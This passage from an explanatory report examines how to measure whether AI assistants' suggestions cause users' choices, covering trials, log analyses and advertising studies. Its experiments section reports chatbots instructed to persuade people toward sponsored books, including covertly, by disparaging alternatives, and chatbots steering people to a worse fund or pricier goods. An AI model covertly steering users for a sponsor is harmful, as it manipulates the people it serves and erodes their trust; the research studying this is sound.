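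Counting the people who do better or worse can also produce circular rankings. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an invented tuberculosis example in which at least half of patients would do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, at least half would do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones, and at least two-thirds would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. An auditor who compared three hotel suggestions this way could find that the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

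### Repeated trials on one user

An assistant could randomly show or withhold suggestions for the same person many times. Medicine calls this an N-of-1 trial. *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials* (Piccininni, Stensrud and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a trial can measure the average effect on that person if their responses are stable over time and one treatment doesn't affect later outcomes.

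The second condition rules out many suggestions because users remember them. Piccininni and colleagues give the example of comparing two vaccines in one person. If the first gives lifelong immunity, nobody can learn what the second would have done. The method suits frequent choices with short-lived effects, such as which of several familiar restaurants to order from, but even then it needs many repetitions. If the assistant makes a suggestion on 20 of 40 evenings and the user follows it about half the time, the standard error of the effect is about 16 percentage points.

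The result is still an average over occasions. If the user orders from a certain restaurant on 60% of evenings with the suggestion and 15% without it, the probability that the suggestion caused any one order that followed it is again between 75% and 100%. The average equals the effect on each occasion only if the user always responds the same way to the same treatment, and a single exception would disprove that.

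Whether a suggestion caused one evening's order may not even have a fixed answer. Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* that an effect on the same person can vary over time and may be partly random. What someone would have ordered without the suggestion may depend on a passing craving or a friend's message. If so, even complete knowledge of the person would give only a probability that they would have ordered the same meal anyway.

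### Asking the user

A user who says "I would have booked it anyway" is guessing, because they never observed what they would have done without the suggestion. They may want to seem independent or to please the questioner, and users often fail to notice that an assistant is promoting something. Piccininni and colleagues note that placebo effects and the patient's desire to please also mislead doctors who try a treatment and see how the patient responds.

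An analyst can check such answers against the experiment. At most 25% of the people who accepted the guesthouse suggestion would have booked it anyway. If 60% say they would have, at least 35% of all those who accepted are wrong, though the check doesn't show which ones. For the conference hotel, the share who would have booked anyway could be anywhere from 28% to 95%, so the check would detect errors only if the share who said so was outside that range.

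Asking users before the coin toss what they plan to do is more useful, because their answer is then a characteristic that can narrow the range. Suppose 14 of 100 users name the guesthouse, and 13 of those 14 would book it if all were shown the suggestion, and also 13 if none were. Of the other 86, 47 would book with the suggestion and 2 without it. The suggestion then causes between 45 and 48 of the 60 bookings made with it, so the probability of necessity is between 75% and 80%, instead of between 75% and 100%. However, the question may change what people do, by making them commit to a plan or think of a hotel they would otherwise have forgotten. The analyst can measure this effect by not asking a random group of users.

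## How much do AI assistants change choices in experiments?

An assistant can change choices a great deal when someone has told it what to sell. In the largest experiment of this kind, instructing chatbots to promote certain books nearly tripled the rate at which people picked those books. Assistants with no such instruction are closer to ordinary use, but there is less evidence about them, and the results are more mixed.

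### A chatbot that promotes books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular eBook readers in the United States to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used a search page, and the rest used a chatbot that ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b. The software designated a fifth of the books it showed as "sponsored", at random. Each of five groups met a different kind of promotion:

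- **Search placement:** the search page listed the sponsored books first.
- **Chat placement:** the chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally.
- **Chat persuasion:** the order was the same, but the researchers instructed the model to persuade people to pick the sponsored book.
- **Persuasion with labels:** the researchers also warned participants about the promotion and marked the books "Sponsored".
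- **Subtle persuasion:** the researchers told the model to persuade people without letting them notice.

The attributable fractions in this table follow from the selection rates.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Attributable fraction, compared with chance (20%) | Attributable fraction, compared with search placement | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11% | – | 2.9% |
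| Chat placement | 26.8% | 25% | 16% | 3.6% |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 67% | 63% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 64% | 60% | 35.1% |
| Subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 51% | 45% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself. The 4.4-point gap between the two placement groups is not statistically significant, and neither is the search page's result of 2.4 points above chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added another 34.4 points. The five models did not differ significantly.

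### Why random sponsorship matters

In a real shop, advertisers pay to promote products they expect to sell, and the shop shows those products to the people most likely to want them. If 61% of shoppers there bought a sponsored product, good prediction could explain much of that. In this experiment, each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it received the five books that best matched its query, and a random draw made one of them the sponsored book. On average, the sponsored books suited people no better than the other four. Without the promotion's influence, people would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so their tastes cannot explain the other 41 percentage points.

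The attributable fraction for chat persuasion is therefore (61.2 − 20)/61.2, or 67%. Using search placement as the baseline gives (61.2 − 22.4)/61.2, or 63%, but this includes the effect of replacing a search page with a chatbot as well as the effect of persuasion. Using chat placement gives 56%, which is a better measure of the instruction's effect because only the instruction differs. As with the guesthouse, these fractions are lower limits on the probability of necessity, and they equal it if the promotion never put anyone off a book.

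Prediction still played a part, because the model could use what it knew about a person to persuade them. After three catalogue searches it had three sponsored books to choose from, and it could give the strongest pitch for the one that best fitted what the person had said. Salvi and colleagues found that the models tied a book to the person's tastes 65 percentage points more often when it was sponsored. The random draw guarantees that the promotion caused the extra choices of sponsored books as a group, but it does not show how many of those choices depended on the model finding a sponsored book that the person was already inclined to like. To measure that, the researchers could have randomly chosen which sponsored book the model promoted to each person.

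The task also made people easy to redirect. Everyone had to choose a book, and all five books matched the same request, so many participants probably had only a slight preference among them. The experiment shows how far a chatbot can steer people from one suitable book to another, but not whether it would lead someone to buy a book they had not planned to buy.

Much of the persuasion consisted of criticising the alternatives. In the chat persuasion group, the models attached caveats or warnings to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and they wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book. They rarely made outright false claims in favour of a sponsored book. Users chose a sponsored book more often when the model was much more discouraging about the unsponsored ones, and this link was stronger than the link for any form of praise. However, the experiment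 did not control when the models used each tactic, so the link may partly reflect differences between users. An auditor who reads only what an assistant writes about its recommended option would miss its criticism of the others.

### Noticing the promotion

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias, and those who had named the books they thought the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score is the share of their named books that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. In the chat persuasion group, 22.3% reported bias, and on average about 80% of the books they named were sponsored, which gives the group an average score of 17.9%.

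The promotion caused the choices of at least 41 in 100 people in this group, but only 22 in 100 reported any bias. So at least 19 in 100 people in the group chose as they did because of the promotion but reported no bias.

Labels and a warning roughly doubled the detection score, but most people still picked a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues conclude that such disclosure is insufficient. The 5.7-point drop in selections of sponsored books was not significant, though given sampling error the true drop could be about 12 points. The two groups also came from separate rounds of recruitment, with the group without labels taking part in January 2026 and the group with labels in February. Some people in the labelled group may have noticed the promotion but not thought of it as bias, because the researchers had announced it.

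### Standing by the choice

Salvi and colleagues next offered each person $1 to give up the book they had picked, to test how much they valued it. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers infer that the models had genuinely convinced people, since people who had only given in to pressure would have been more likely to take the money.

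The test supports that inference only weakly. About two-thirds of the participants preferred a dollar to a book, even though the average price in the catalogue was $7.40, so few people in any group were strongly attached to their choice. Each group's figure also combines people who picked a sponsored book with people who did not. With about 400 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a true difference of 5 points.

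The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books had been sponsored and repeated the offer. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups, which means that roughly one in seven of those who had kept it now took the dollar. It fell by 3.2 points after chat placement and by a non-significant 1.2 points after search placement. Some people may have reconsidered the book, while others may simply have resented the manipulation. Resentment would help to explain why the labelled group reacted as strongly as the others, even though its members had known about the sponsorship from the start. (In the end nobody received a book. The researchers ran into logistical problems and paid out the price in cash, but they learned of this only after collecting the data, so it can't have affected the choices.)

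### Other instructed assistants

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with GPT-4 that used a simpler choice. A shopping assistant subtly steered each participant towards one of two products before a hypothetical purchase. The researchers estimate that about 36% of participants would have switched products if the assistant had steered them the other way. The 36% is a comparison between two opposite suggestions, so it is larger than the uplift over no suggestion. If both directions were equally effective, each would account for about 18 percentage points. The steering went unnoticed by 39% of participants, but it also had a significant effect on those who noticed it.

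In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was designed to be better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, while a chatbot that promoted the worse fund cut that share by almost 30 points. The influence was no weaker when the researchers presented the chatbot as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers with a financial incentive also moved people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less. Both chatbots produced positive uplift for the fund they promoted, so an auditor who measured only uplift could not tell the one that helped people from the one that cost them money.

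Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, gave 179 people everyday tasks and a chatbot that either had no advertisements, slipped them into its answers or labelled them. Many participants reported that the chatbot had influenced their decisions, though they could only guess what they would have done without it. Tang and Shin note that OpenAI, which has begun to put advertisements in ChatGPT, says it will not let them alter the chatbot's replies. If so, experiments in which the sponsor's instructions shape every reply describe what ChatGPT could do but don't estimate what it does now.

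### Assistants with no instruction to sell

In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) gave 265 people 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they did not spend. One group used ordinary online search, a second used standard ChatGPT, a third used standard Gemini, and a fourth used a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had told to steer people towards more expensive products within the budget.

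The chatbot groups spent more than the search group. The increase averaged over one euro for the customised ChatGPT, according to Zac and Gal's ProMarket article, and was smaller for the standard chatbots. The more expensive purchases had no better user ratings on Amazon, but ratings are a rough guide to quality because buyers may expect less of a cheap T-shirt and rate it accordingly. The size of the increase is uncertain, especially for the standard chatbots, because the groups averaged only 66 people.

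Zac and Gal trace part of the extra spending to which products people saw. Amazon's search favours best sellers, while the chatbots favoured established brands, which tend to cost more. This effect can occur even when a chatbot has no instruction to sell. The chatbots' wording also added to the spending. For example, one urged someone shopping for a black T-shirt to spend a little more on one that would last. People in the chatbot groups reported less trust and found the task harder than people in the search group, so greater trust in the chatbots is unlikely to explain the extra spending.

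In a larger experiment with no sales motive, Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, asked 362 people in New York and New Jersey to pick a live event from a list of about 4,000. One in 20 won either a ticket to the chosen event or cash, so people had a reason to pick something they would attend. One group searched with menus and a text box, another could only chat with an assistant, and a third had both.

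| | Menus | Chat only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value placed on the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |
| Satisfaction with the event (1 to 7) | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |
| Minutes spent searching | 2.75 | 3.57 | 2.91 |
| Event categories searched, out of 3 | 1.87 | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| Chose one of the first ten events shown | 49% | 63% | 53% |

People who could only chat were significantly less satisfied with their event than those with menus. They also placed a lower value on it, but that difference could be due to chance. Chat narrowed what people considered, even though the assistant had no reason to favour any event. Without a menu, people asked for what they already had in mind, and one person asked for food events, which were not on the list. The negative effect was concentrated among people who reported starting with no particular event in mind, who valued their choice about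 $16 less with chat than with menus. Allu and Kagan asked what people had in mind at the start only after the search, so the search itself may have influenced the answers.

People who chatted were also more likely to take one of the first ten events on the screen. Allu and Kagan attribute this to fatigue from writing requests and waiting for replies. The order of the events may be a simpler explanation for some of the effect. The assistant listed the closest matches first, while the menus listed events by date, so the first ten were more likely to be relevant in the chat group. Adding the assistant to the menus changed little, but half the people who had both never typed anything.

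An assistant can also change decisions for the better. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), by the behavioural research company BIT, reports an experiment in which 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States made hypothetical decisions. In one scenario, they had booked a hotel room for a club meeting when a better room became available for free. Without an assistant, people who had paid a $300 fee were 29 percentage points more likely to stay with the hotel than people who had paid a $30 deposit, although neither payment was refundable. Among people who had to consult the assistant, the gap was 16 points. In another scenario, a taxi driver had taken the more reliable of two routes. Without the assistant, people were 32 points more likely to abandon that route after one unlucky delay than after a smooth trip. The gap was 10 points among those who consulted it.

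The same assistant made people more susceptible to a decoy, an inferior option that makes a similar one look attractive. BIT offered participants a cheap online magazine subscription and a more expensive full package that included both the online and print editions. It also offered half of them a decoy, the print edition alone at the same price as the full package. The decoy increased choices of the full package among people who consulted the assistant, but not among people without it. In BIT's own tests, the assistant sometimes explained the decoy correctly and then recommended the full package.

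BIT later removed the assistant and gave everyone two similar decisions, and the groups no longer differed significantly. But 30% of those who had to consult the assistant dropped out before the end, compared with 6% of those without it. The people who stayed may have been more patient or more interested in AI, so differences between the groups may partly reflect who dropped out.

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with real purchases, run by a large international shopping site where one of the researchers worked and two were consultants. In September and October 2023, about 44,600 customers sent the site a question before buying anything. A random two-thirds got answers from an AI chatbot, and the others got an automatic message that no customer service was available. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3% and the share of customers who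 bought anything by about 22%.

A 22% increase means an attributable fraction of 0.22/1.22, or 18%, so more than four in five buyers who had the chatbot would have bought without it. The average purchase rate was about 7%, so the increase was only a little over 1 percentage point. Even this may overstate the effect of the chatbot's answers, because a message refusing help could have driven some customers away. Returns did not rise and ratings did not fall, so there is no sign that the chatbot led people to buy things they regretted. The site did not release the conversations, so Fang and colleagues can't separate the effect of useful information from that of persuasive wording.

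These four experiments vary whether people have an assistant, or which one they have. None of them randomizes which option an uninstructed assistant endorses, whereas the MovieLens experiment randomized which films were recommended. They therefore measure the effect of the whole assistant, and the uplift from one of its ordinary suggestions remains unknown.

### From experiments to everyday use

Most of these studies recruited paid participants for a single session and gave them little to lose. Someone who spends 11 minutes choosing a free book has less reason to check a chatbot's advice than someone spending their own money on a laptop. But the studies could also understate how much assistants influence everyday choices, because a person who has relied on the same assistant for a year may trust it more than a new user does, and the assistant could use those conversations to tailor its suggestions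 more closely. Single sessions can't show which of these differences matters more, and the month-long trials covered in a later section mostly concern other kinds of choice. The retailer's trial didn't use paid participants, but its chatbot dates from 2023 and only answered questions about products.

Spotify has published a holdout test of its recommendations, but no developer of a general-purpose assistant appears to have published one for its suggestions. The closest substitute is an experiment in which Agarwal and Sen used a browser extension to remove Google's AI Overviews for two weeks. They found some evidence that the overviews replaced more website visits among people who were comfortable with AI tools, so an average over all users may understate the effect on those who use assistants most.

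When companies publish figures, they usually compare people who use an assistant with people who don't. According to The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, Walmart's chief executive told investors that shoppers who used the company's assistant, Sparky, spent roughly 35% more than those who did not. Like Amazon's figure, this one is flawed because shoppers decide for themselves whether to use the assistant.

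## What can logs show when nobody has run an experiment?

Most people who want to measure an assistant's influence can't withhold its suggestions at random, and at best have a log of what users saw and did next. The log gives the acceptance rate, p1, but not the baseline rate, p0, for the same users, so the analyst has to find a substitute. Every substitute depends on an identifying assumption, a claim about how people would have behaved otherwise that lets the analyst interpret a pattern in the data as an effect. Random assignment justifies this assumption in an experiment, but an analyst who only has logs must argue for it.

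### Sudden jumps in traffic

Sharma and colleagues looked for outside events that could stand in for random assignment. Their data came from 2.1 million people who had installed the Bing Toolbar and agreed to share their browsing. Between September 2013 and May 2014, these people made 23.4 million visits to Amazon product pages. Amazon's web addresses contained a code for how each visitor had arrived, so the researchers could separate clicks on recommendations from direct visits, such as those made through search.

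Some clicks on recommendations are causal, because the visitor would not otherwise have seen the recommended product. Others are what Sharma and colleagues call convenience clicks, which take visitors to a page they would have found anyway. Correlated demand makes convenience clicks common, and the log doesn't show which clicks they are. But suppose one product's page suddenly gets many more visitors, while direct visits to the product recommended there stay flat. Demand for the recommended product seems not to have changed, so the number of convenience clicks shouldn't have changed either. Any extra clicks are then causal:

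causal click rate = extra clicks on the recommendation / extra visits to the page that shows it

Economists call the jump an instrument. It changes how many people see the recommendation, and researchers must assume that it affects visits to the recommended product in no other way. That assumption could fail. For example, a television interview with the writer George Saunders sent people to the Amazon page for his new book, but it may also have made them want his older books, which Amazon recommended on the same page.

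Suppose a rucksack's page normally gets 100 visits a week, which lead to 12 clicks on recommendations. One day it gets 1,000 extra visits and 30 extra clicks, so the recommendations cause clicks on 3% of visits. At that rate, they cause at most 3 of the 12 clicks from the usual 100 visits, so at least 9 would have happened anyway.

The real results were similar. The researchers counted a jump only if a product's visits that day were at least five times its daily median, five times the previous day's visits and five times the previous week's daily average. They found 4,774 jumps, affecting 4,126 products. In 4,314 of them, direct visits to the recommended products varied by no more than 30% of the size of the jump. The causal click rate was about 3%, which implied that at least 75% of clicks on recommendations would have happened anyway.

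If the assumption is wrong, the method could overestimate or underestimate the causal share. Someone who wants Saunders's older books after the interview may click on the recommendation instead of searching for them. Direct visits then stay flat even though demand has risen, and the method counts these convenience clicks as causal, so the true causal share would be even lower than a quarter. The greater threat to the 75% figure is that people who arrive in a sudden rush may differ from ordinary visitors. If they came for one product and didn't want to browse, they would click less, and the method would underestimate the causal share. Sharma and colleagues found that visitors during jumps were not a random sample, because they were somewhat more likely to have a strong interest in the product's category. Leaving out the Christmas season made no significant difference.

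Requiring direct visits to be flatter removes more correlated demand, but it also selects for recommended products that few people want, which lowers the estimate.

As a check, the researchers applied their 25% figure to all of Amazon's recommendation traffic, which made up about 30% of visits to product pages. This implied that recommendations caused about 8% of visits, in line with the 5–9% increase in the Latin American field experiment, although the sites differ. These figures describe an older design, in which lists headed "Customers who bought this also bought" were the same for every visitor. They cover only page visits because the toolbar data could not reliably identify purchases.

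### A choice model at Netflix

A choice model can estimate the effect for everyone, not just for the people and products that a jump in traffic happens to reach, but it requires more assumptions. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) fitted one to 35 days of viewing by about two million US Netflix users in early 2025. Five of the six authors worked for Netflix and hold a financial stake in it. The sixth, Aridor, who also worked on the MovieLens experiment, was a paid contractor.

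The model assumes that each day a user watches either one of about 7,000 titles or nothing. It gives every title a score for that user:

score = fit with the user's tastes + bonus if Netflix recommends the title + random variation

The model estimates a user's tastes from what they have watched. The bonus depends on the title and its position on the home page. A standard formula, the logit, then turns the scores into probabilities, so a bonus multiplies the odds that the user picks the title. A bonus that triples the odds raises a 1% chance of watching to 2.9%, and a 10% chance to 25%. The researchers estimate p0 by removing the title from the user's recommendations and recalculating.

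Netflix recommends titles to people it expects to like them, so the model has to separate the bonus from taste. It relies on Netflix varying some recommendations at random to learn what people like. The identifying assumption is that chance decides who gets a particular recommendation among users the recommender can't distinguish. If the recommender uses information about taste that the model lacks, the model will attribute viewing caused by that taste to the bonus.

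Zielnicki and colleagues tested the model against a randomised experiment. For five weeks, each of eight groups of about a million users saw more recommendations from one category, such as films, and fewer from others. When a title loses viewers because Netflix shows it less, some of them switch to other titles and some watch nothing. The model's predictions of where the viewing would go correlated at 0.86 with the experimental results. The researchers also re-estimated the bonuses using part of the experiment's data instead of Netflix's routine variation and got similar results, which supports the identifying assumption more directly.

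They then asked why people watch the titles Netflix recommends to them. They took the probability that a user watches a title recommended to them and subtracted the probability that an average user watches the same title without a recommendation. This difference has three parts.

| Part of the gap | How the model calculates it | Share of the gap | Prediction or effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | How much likelier the targeted users are than average users to watch without a recommendation | 51.3% | Prediction |
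| Exposure | The uplift from recommending the title to average users | 6.8% | Effect |
| Targeting | The extra uplift among the targeted users | 41.9% | Effect, increased by choosing responsive users |

Unlike exposure in the MovieLens experiment, "exposure" in this table includes a recommendation.

Exposure and targeting together are the recommendation's whole effect on the people who receive it, and they make up 48.7% of the gap. Average users rarely watch any given title unprompted, so the gap accounts for nearly all the viewing by targeted users. By this estimate, recommendations therefore caused a little under half of the viewing of recommended titles (the attributable fraction), and the rest would have happened without them.

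The targeting share depends heavily on the form of the model. Zielnicki and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus is the same for every user, so the model can't represent people who are unusually responsive to recommendations. The logit formula turns that bonus into 15 percentage points for a fan with a 10% chance of watching and 1.9 points for an indifferent user with a 1% chance. The model therefore tends to find larger effects among the people whom Netflix targets. But a fan may have been about to search for the title anyway, so the recommendation may add little. The experiment doesn't settle this, because it compared total viewing of each title and not the responses of fans and other users. Withholding individual recommendations at random, as Spotify does, would test this directly.

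The researchers also simulated other recommenders. They estimate that showing everyone the most popular titles would reduce the chance that a user watches anything on a given day by 12%, and choosing titles at random would reduce it by 16%. Going back to a technique that Netflix used about ten years earlier would reduce it by only 4%.

### Before and after a chatbot's recommendation

Netflix can see both what it recommends and what users watch, but a chatbot's developer often can't see what a user does next. For example, someone who reads about a running watch in ChatGPT may search for it on Google two days later, and Google's log won't show where the idea came from.

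In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) followed such people through a panel of volunteers who shared their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their event study compared behaviour before and after an assistant named a brand. Both authors work for Scrunch AI, a company that sells this kind of measurement. They withhold the size of the panel and of every group in the analysis as commercially sensitive.

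Their main analysis covers brands that the assistant recommended to people who had not searched for the brand, visited its website or viewed it at a retailer in the previous week. They compared what each person did in the seven days after the recommendation with a baseline of the same person's behaviour in week-long windows that began 14, 21 and 28 days before it. They call these earlier windows placebos because the recommendation could not have affected behaviour before it happened.

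| Within seven days, the person | Earlier weeks | After the recommendation | Rise (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched Google for the brand | 2.9% | 7.2% | 4.3 points (3.1 to 5.5) |
| Visited the brand's website | 3.1% | 5.5% | 2.4 points (1.4 to 3.5) |
| Viewed the brand at a retailer | 0.8% | 1.8% | 1.0 point (0.3 to 1.7) |

If the recommendation caused the whole rise, the attributable fraction is 60% for searches, 44% for website visits and 56% for retailer visits. The study did not observe purchases. Very few people reached the brand through a link in the assistant's answer, so counting only clicks on those links would have missed nearly all of this activity.

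Iannelli and Ai assume that, without the recommendation, people would have behaved as they did in the earlier weeks. This may be wrong, because someone who asks about running watches is probably shopping for one and would have looked up some brands anyway. They therefore looked at rival brands that the assistant could have named in the same answer but didn't. Searches for those brands rose by only 0.6 points, compared with 4.4 points for the recommended brands. A general interest in running watches, or a busy week online, should have raised searches for both groups of brands.

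When the researchers included every mention of a brand, visits to the brand's website rose by 2.37 points afterwards. But visits were already 1.68 points above the baseline in the three days before the mention, while visits to rivals that weren't mentioned were flat. Many of the mentions were incidental references to products people already used, such as "your Netflix download", and these existing customers were visiting the website for their own reasons. After the researchers adjusted for the earlier rise and for the rival brands, only about 0.5 points remained, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the effect almost fivefold.

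That is why the main analysis leaves out people with recent activity. But leaving them out also removes the warning sign, since people chosen for having no activity in the previous week can't show a rise during that week. The researchers also report a larger effect, 5.4 points for searches, among people with no activity for 28 days. This adds little support because the baseline windows fall within those 28 days, so the baseline must be zero and any later search counts as part of the rise.

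The study can't rule out that a person was already becoming interested in the brand the assistant named. Suppose someone asks an assistant which running watch to buy. The assistant recommends Garmin, which the person would probably have looked up anyway, and leaves out a brand that few people would have considered. Searches for Garmin then rise more than searches for the other brand, even if the recommendation had no effect. Comparing named brands with unnamed ones can't remove this bias, because the assistant chose which brands to name.

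Two further results make this explanation less likely to account for the whole rise. Searches still rose by 4.3 points among people who had shown no recent interest in any of the tracked brands in the category, and by 3.4 points when the assistant mentioned the brand first. Iannelli and Ai acknowledge that settling the question would take a randomised experiment.

Comparisons between users can also be misleading in these data. Searches rose by 6.6 points after a recommendation from ChatGPT and by 1.5 points after one from Gemini, but the difference was not significant among people who used both. ChatGPT's users were simply more active online, and were about three times as likely as Gemini's users to look up fantasy creatures that their assistant had mentioned.

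### Log estimates checked against experiments

Advertising offers the best evidence on how wrong such methods can be, because researchers have analysed the same campaigns with and without a control group. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) used 15 experiments that Facebook ran for advertisers in 2015. Facebook had randomly chosen some users not to be shown the advertisements, so the researchers could measure the true effect, apart from sampling error. To see what an analyst without an experiment would find, they then left out this control group and compared users who saw the advertisements with users who could have seen them but didn't, adjusting for characteristics such as age, location and activity on Facebook.

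They report results as "lift", the increase over the baseline rate as a percentage of that rate. In one retailer's campaign, the true lift in purchases was 73%. Users who saw the advertisements bought 3.16 times as often as those who didn't, an apparent lift of 216% (the paper gives 316%, apparently by forgetting to subtract the baseline). Matching users by age and gender left the estimate about the same, at 222%. With all the available data, the best method gave 74%, but other methods gave estimates from 37% to 100%, and nobody could have known which to believe without the experiment.

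The estimates for other campaigns were much less accurate. In one, the true lift was 2.4% and the closest estimate was 1,306%. Only 6.6% of eligible users had seen those advertisements, so Facebook's software could be very selective in choosing the users most likely to buy. In another, the true lift was also 2.4%, but most methods produced negative estimates, which would mean that the advertisements had reduced purchases. In half of the 14 campaigns that tracked purchases, the estimates were off by more than a factor of three.

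Better data and newer methods helped only a little. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) repeated the exercise with 663 Facebook experiments and over 5,000 pieces of information about each user. It tried matching and double machine learning, which, like a doubly robust learner, combines predictions of who will see an advertisement with predictions of who will respond. The table gives the median lifts.

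| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding it to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying it | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For the final steps, a lift of 5% means an attributable fraction of about 5%. The estimate from double machine learning would give 19%, and the one from matching would give 39%. Both methods usually came closer to the truth than a plain comparison of people who saw the advertisements with people who didn't, but not close enough to rely on. They did better for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. New customers rarely buy unprompted, so there is less baseline activity to mistake for an effect.

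Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Each time someone opens a page, Facebook holds an ad auction that uses newly updated predictions about that person. It doesn't keep all of this information, so analysts can't adjust for every reason someone was shown an ad. One author worked at Meta, Facebook's parent company, but the finding that common methods exaggerate the effects of advertising doesn't favor a company that sells ads.

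The same difficulty appears outside advertising. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) uses data from a feature launch that included both a randomised trial and a group in which uptake was not random. Flexible doubly robust methods beat simple regression, but no method came close to the experimental result for the outcome labelled "targeted".

An assistant's developer has an advantage over Facebook's analysts because it can store the conversation, which is most of what a suggestion depends on. Many assistants also generate text partly at random, so the same conversation might lead to the guesthouse one time and a chain hotel another. A developer could rerun stored conversations to estimate how often each one leads to the guesthouse, then use that probability to weight users, as in an audit with unequal chances of withholding. This would work only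 for suggestions that vary between runs, and only if the developer reruns the same model with the same inputs.

Logs become much more useful when an analyst has experiments to calibrate them. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, trained a model on 2,226 Meta advertising experiments to predict a campaign's true effect from its logged results. These results included the number of purchases that followed a click on the ad. That count is a poor measure of the effect by itself, but it can help predict the effect if its errors tend to be similar in campaigns with similar logs. The model explained 88% of the variation in effects per dollar between campaigns left out of its training, whereas treating the purchases that followed a click as the effect explained only 19%.

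An assistant's developer could similarly run holdouts for some kinds of suggestion and use the results to predict the uplift of others. It would need many holdouts, because the advertising model explained only 37% of the variation when trained on 50 experiments and 72% when trained on 400. The model was also less accurate for advertisers and years missing from its training data, so a developer whose assistant changes every few months would need to keep running new experiments.

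## Did the suggestion change what the user wants, or only what the user chose?

Experiments and logs can show that a suggestion caused 45 extra guesthouse bookings per 100 users, but not why those users booked. They may have noticed a place they would have missed, learned something about it, taken the easiest option, or found it awkward to turn the suggestion down. The suggestion changed their preferences only if they developed a lasting liking for small guesthouses.

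### Five routes and their tests

| Route | What the suggestion changes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The user knows that the guesthouse exists | Show it to a comparison group without recommending it |
| Information | The user expects a better stay there | Ask what users expect, or give a comparison group the same facts without a suggestion |
| Saved effort | The guesthouse is the easiest hotel to book | Make every hotel equally easy to book |
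| Social pressure | Saying no feels awkward or risky | Let some users choose where nobody, including the assistant, sees the choice |
| Taste | The user likes a different kind of hotel | Observe later choices made without the assistant |

In the earlier example, a plain list of ten hotels raised guesthouse bookings from 15 to 35 per 100 users, and the assistant's endorsement added another 25. Those 25 bookings can have several causes. Suppose the assistant offers to book the guesthouse with one tap, while the other hotels require a search. If offering one-tap booking for all ten hotels reduces the 25 extra bookings to 18, saved effort accounted for 7 of them.

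To test whether a suggestion worked by giving users information, an analyst can ask them what they expect of an option before and after the suggestion, as Aridor and colleagues did with films. But a belief can change alongside a choice without causing it. A better test is to give a comparison group the same facts, such as the quiet courtyard, without the suggestion. If that group books just as often as users who saw the suggestion, information is enough to explain the effect.

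A change in taste is the hardest effect to isolate, because staying at a guesthouse also teaches people about guesthouses. Suppose that six months later, on trips planned without the assistant, 30 of every 100 users who once got the suggestion choose a small guesthouse, compared with 21 of every 100 in the holdout. Saved effort and awkwardness can't explain this 9-point difference, because the assistant is no longer involved. But some users may have learned that small guesthouses are quieter than they thought and be acting on an old preference for quiet. Giving both groups detailed reviews of the later hotels would reduce the effect of what they learned. The analyst should also compare everyone in the two groups, including those who didn't book the first guesthouse, because the people who did book it probably liked such places more to begin with.

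### When it is costly to depart from a recommendation

A recommendation can change a choice without changing beliefs or lasting tastes. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model people for whom a mistake is worse if they made it against advice. One example is a judge who fears repercussions for releasing a defendant whom an algorithm recommended jailing. The reason can also be psychological. People tend to feel losses from a reference point more than equal gains, and the recommended option may become that point.

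The model has a safe option and a risky one. For a traveller, these could be a familiar chain hotel and the guesthouse. Let c₁ be the loss from choosing the chain hotel when the guesthouse would have been good, and c₂ the loss from a bad stay at the guesthouse. With no recommendation, the traveller should book the guesthouse if the probability of a bad stay is at most

p* = c₁/(c₁ + c₂)

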